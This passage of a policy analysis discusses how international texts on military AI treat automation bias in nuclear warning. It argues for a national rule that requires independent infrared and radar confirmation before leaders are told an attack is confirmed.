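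Two broader international texts address automation bias, but not nuclear warning in particular. A political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, asks states to train people to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect and correct automation bias. Training would help an operator question a result, but neither passage quoted by Kahn and colleagues requires that the operator receive separate sensor data.

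A commitment that extended to warning data would have to cover the information people receive before they decide. For example, a government could promise not to tell its leaders that two sensors had confirmed an attack unless separate infrared and radar assessments had each found one. Other countries could hardly verify this, because the software and displays are secret. But a government could adopt the rule without waiting for an agreement, since it would reduce the risk of its own leaders acting on a false alarm.
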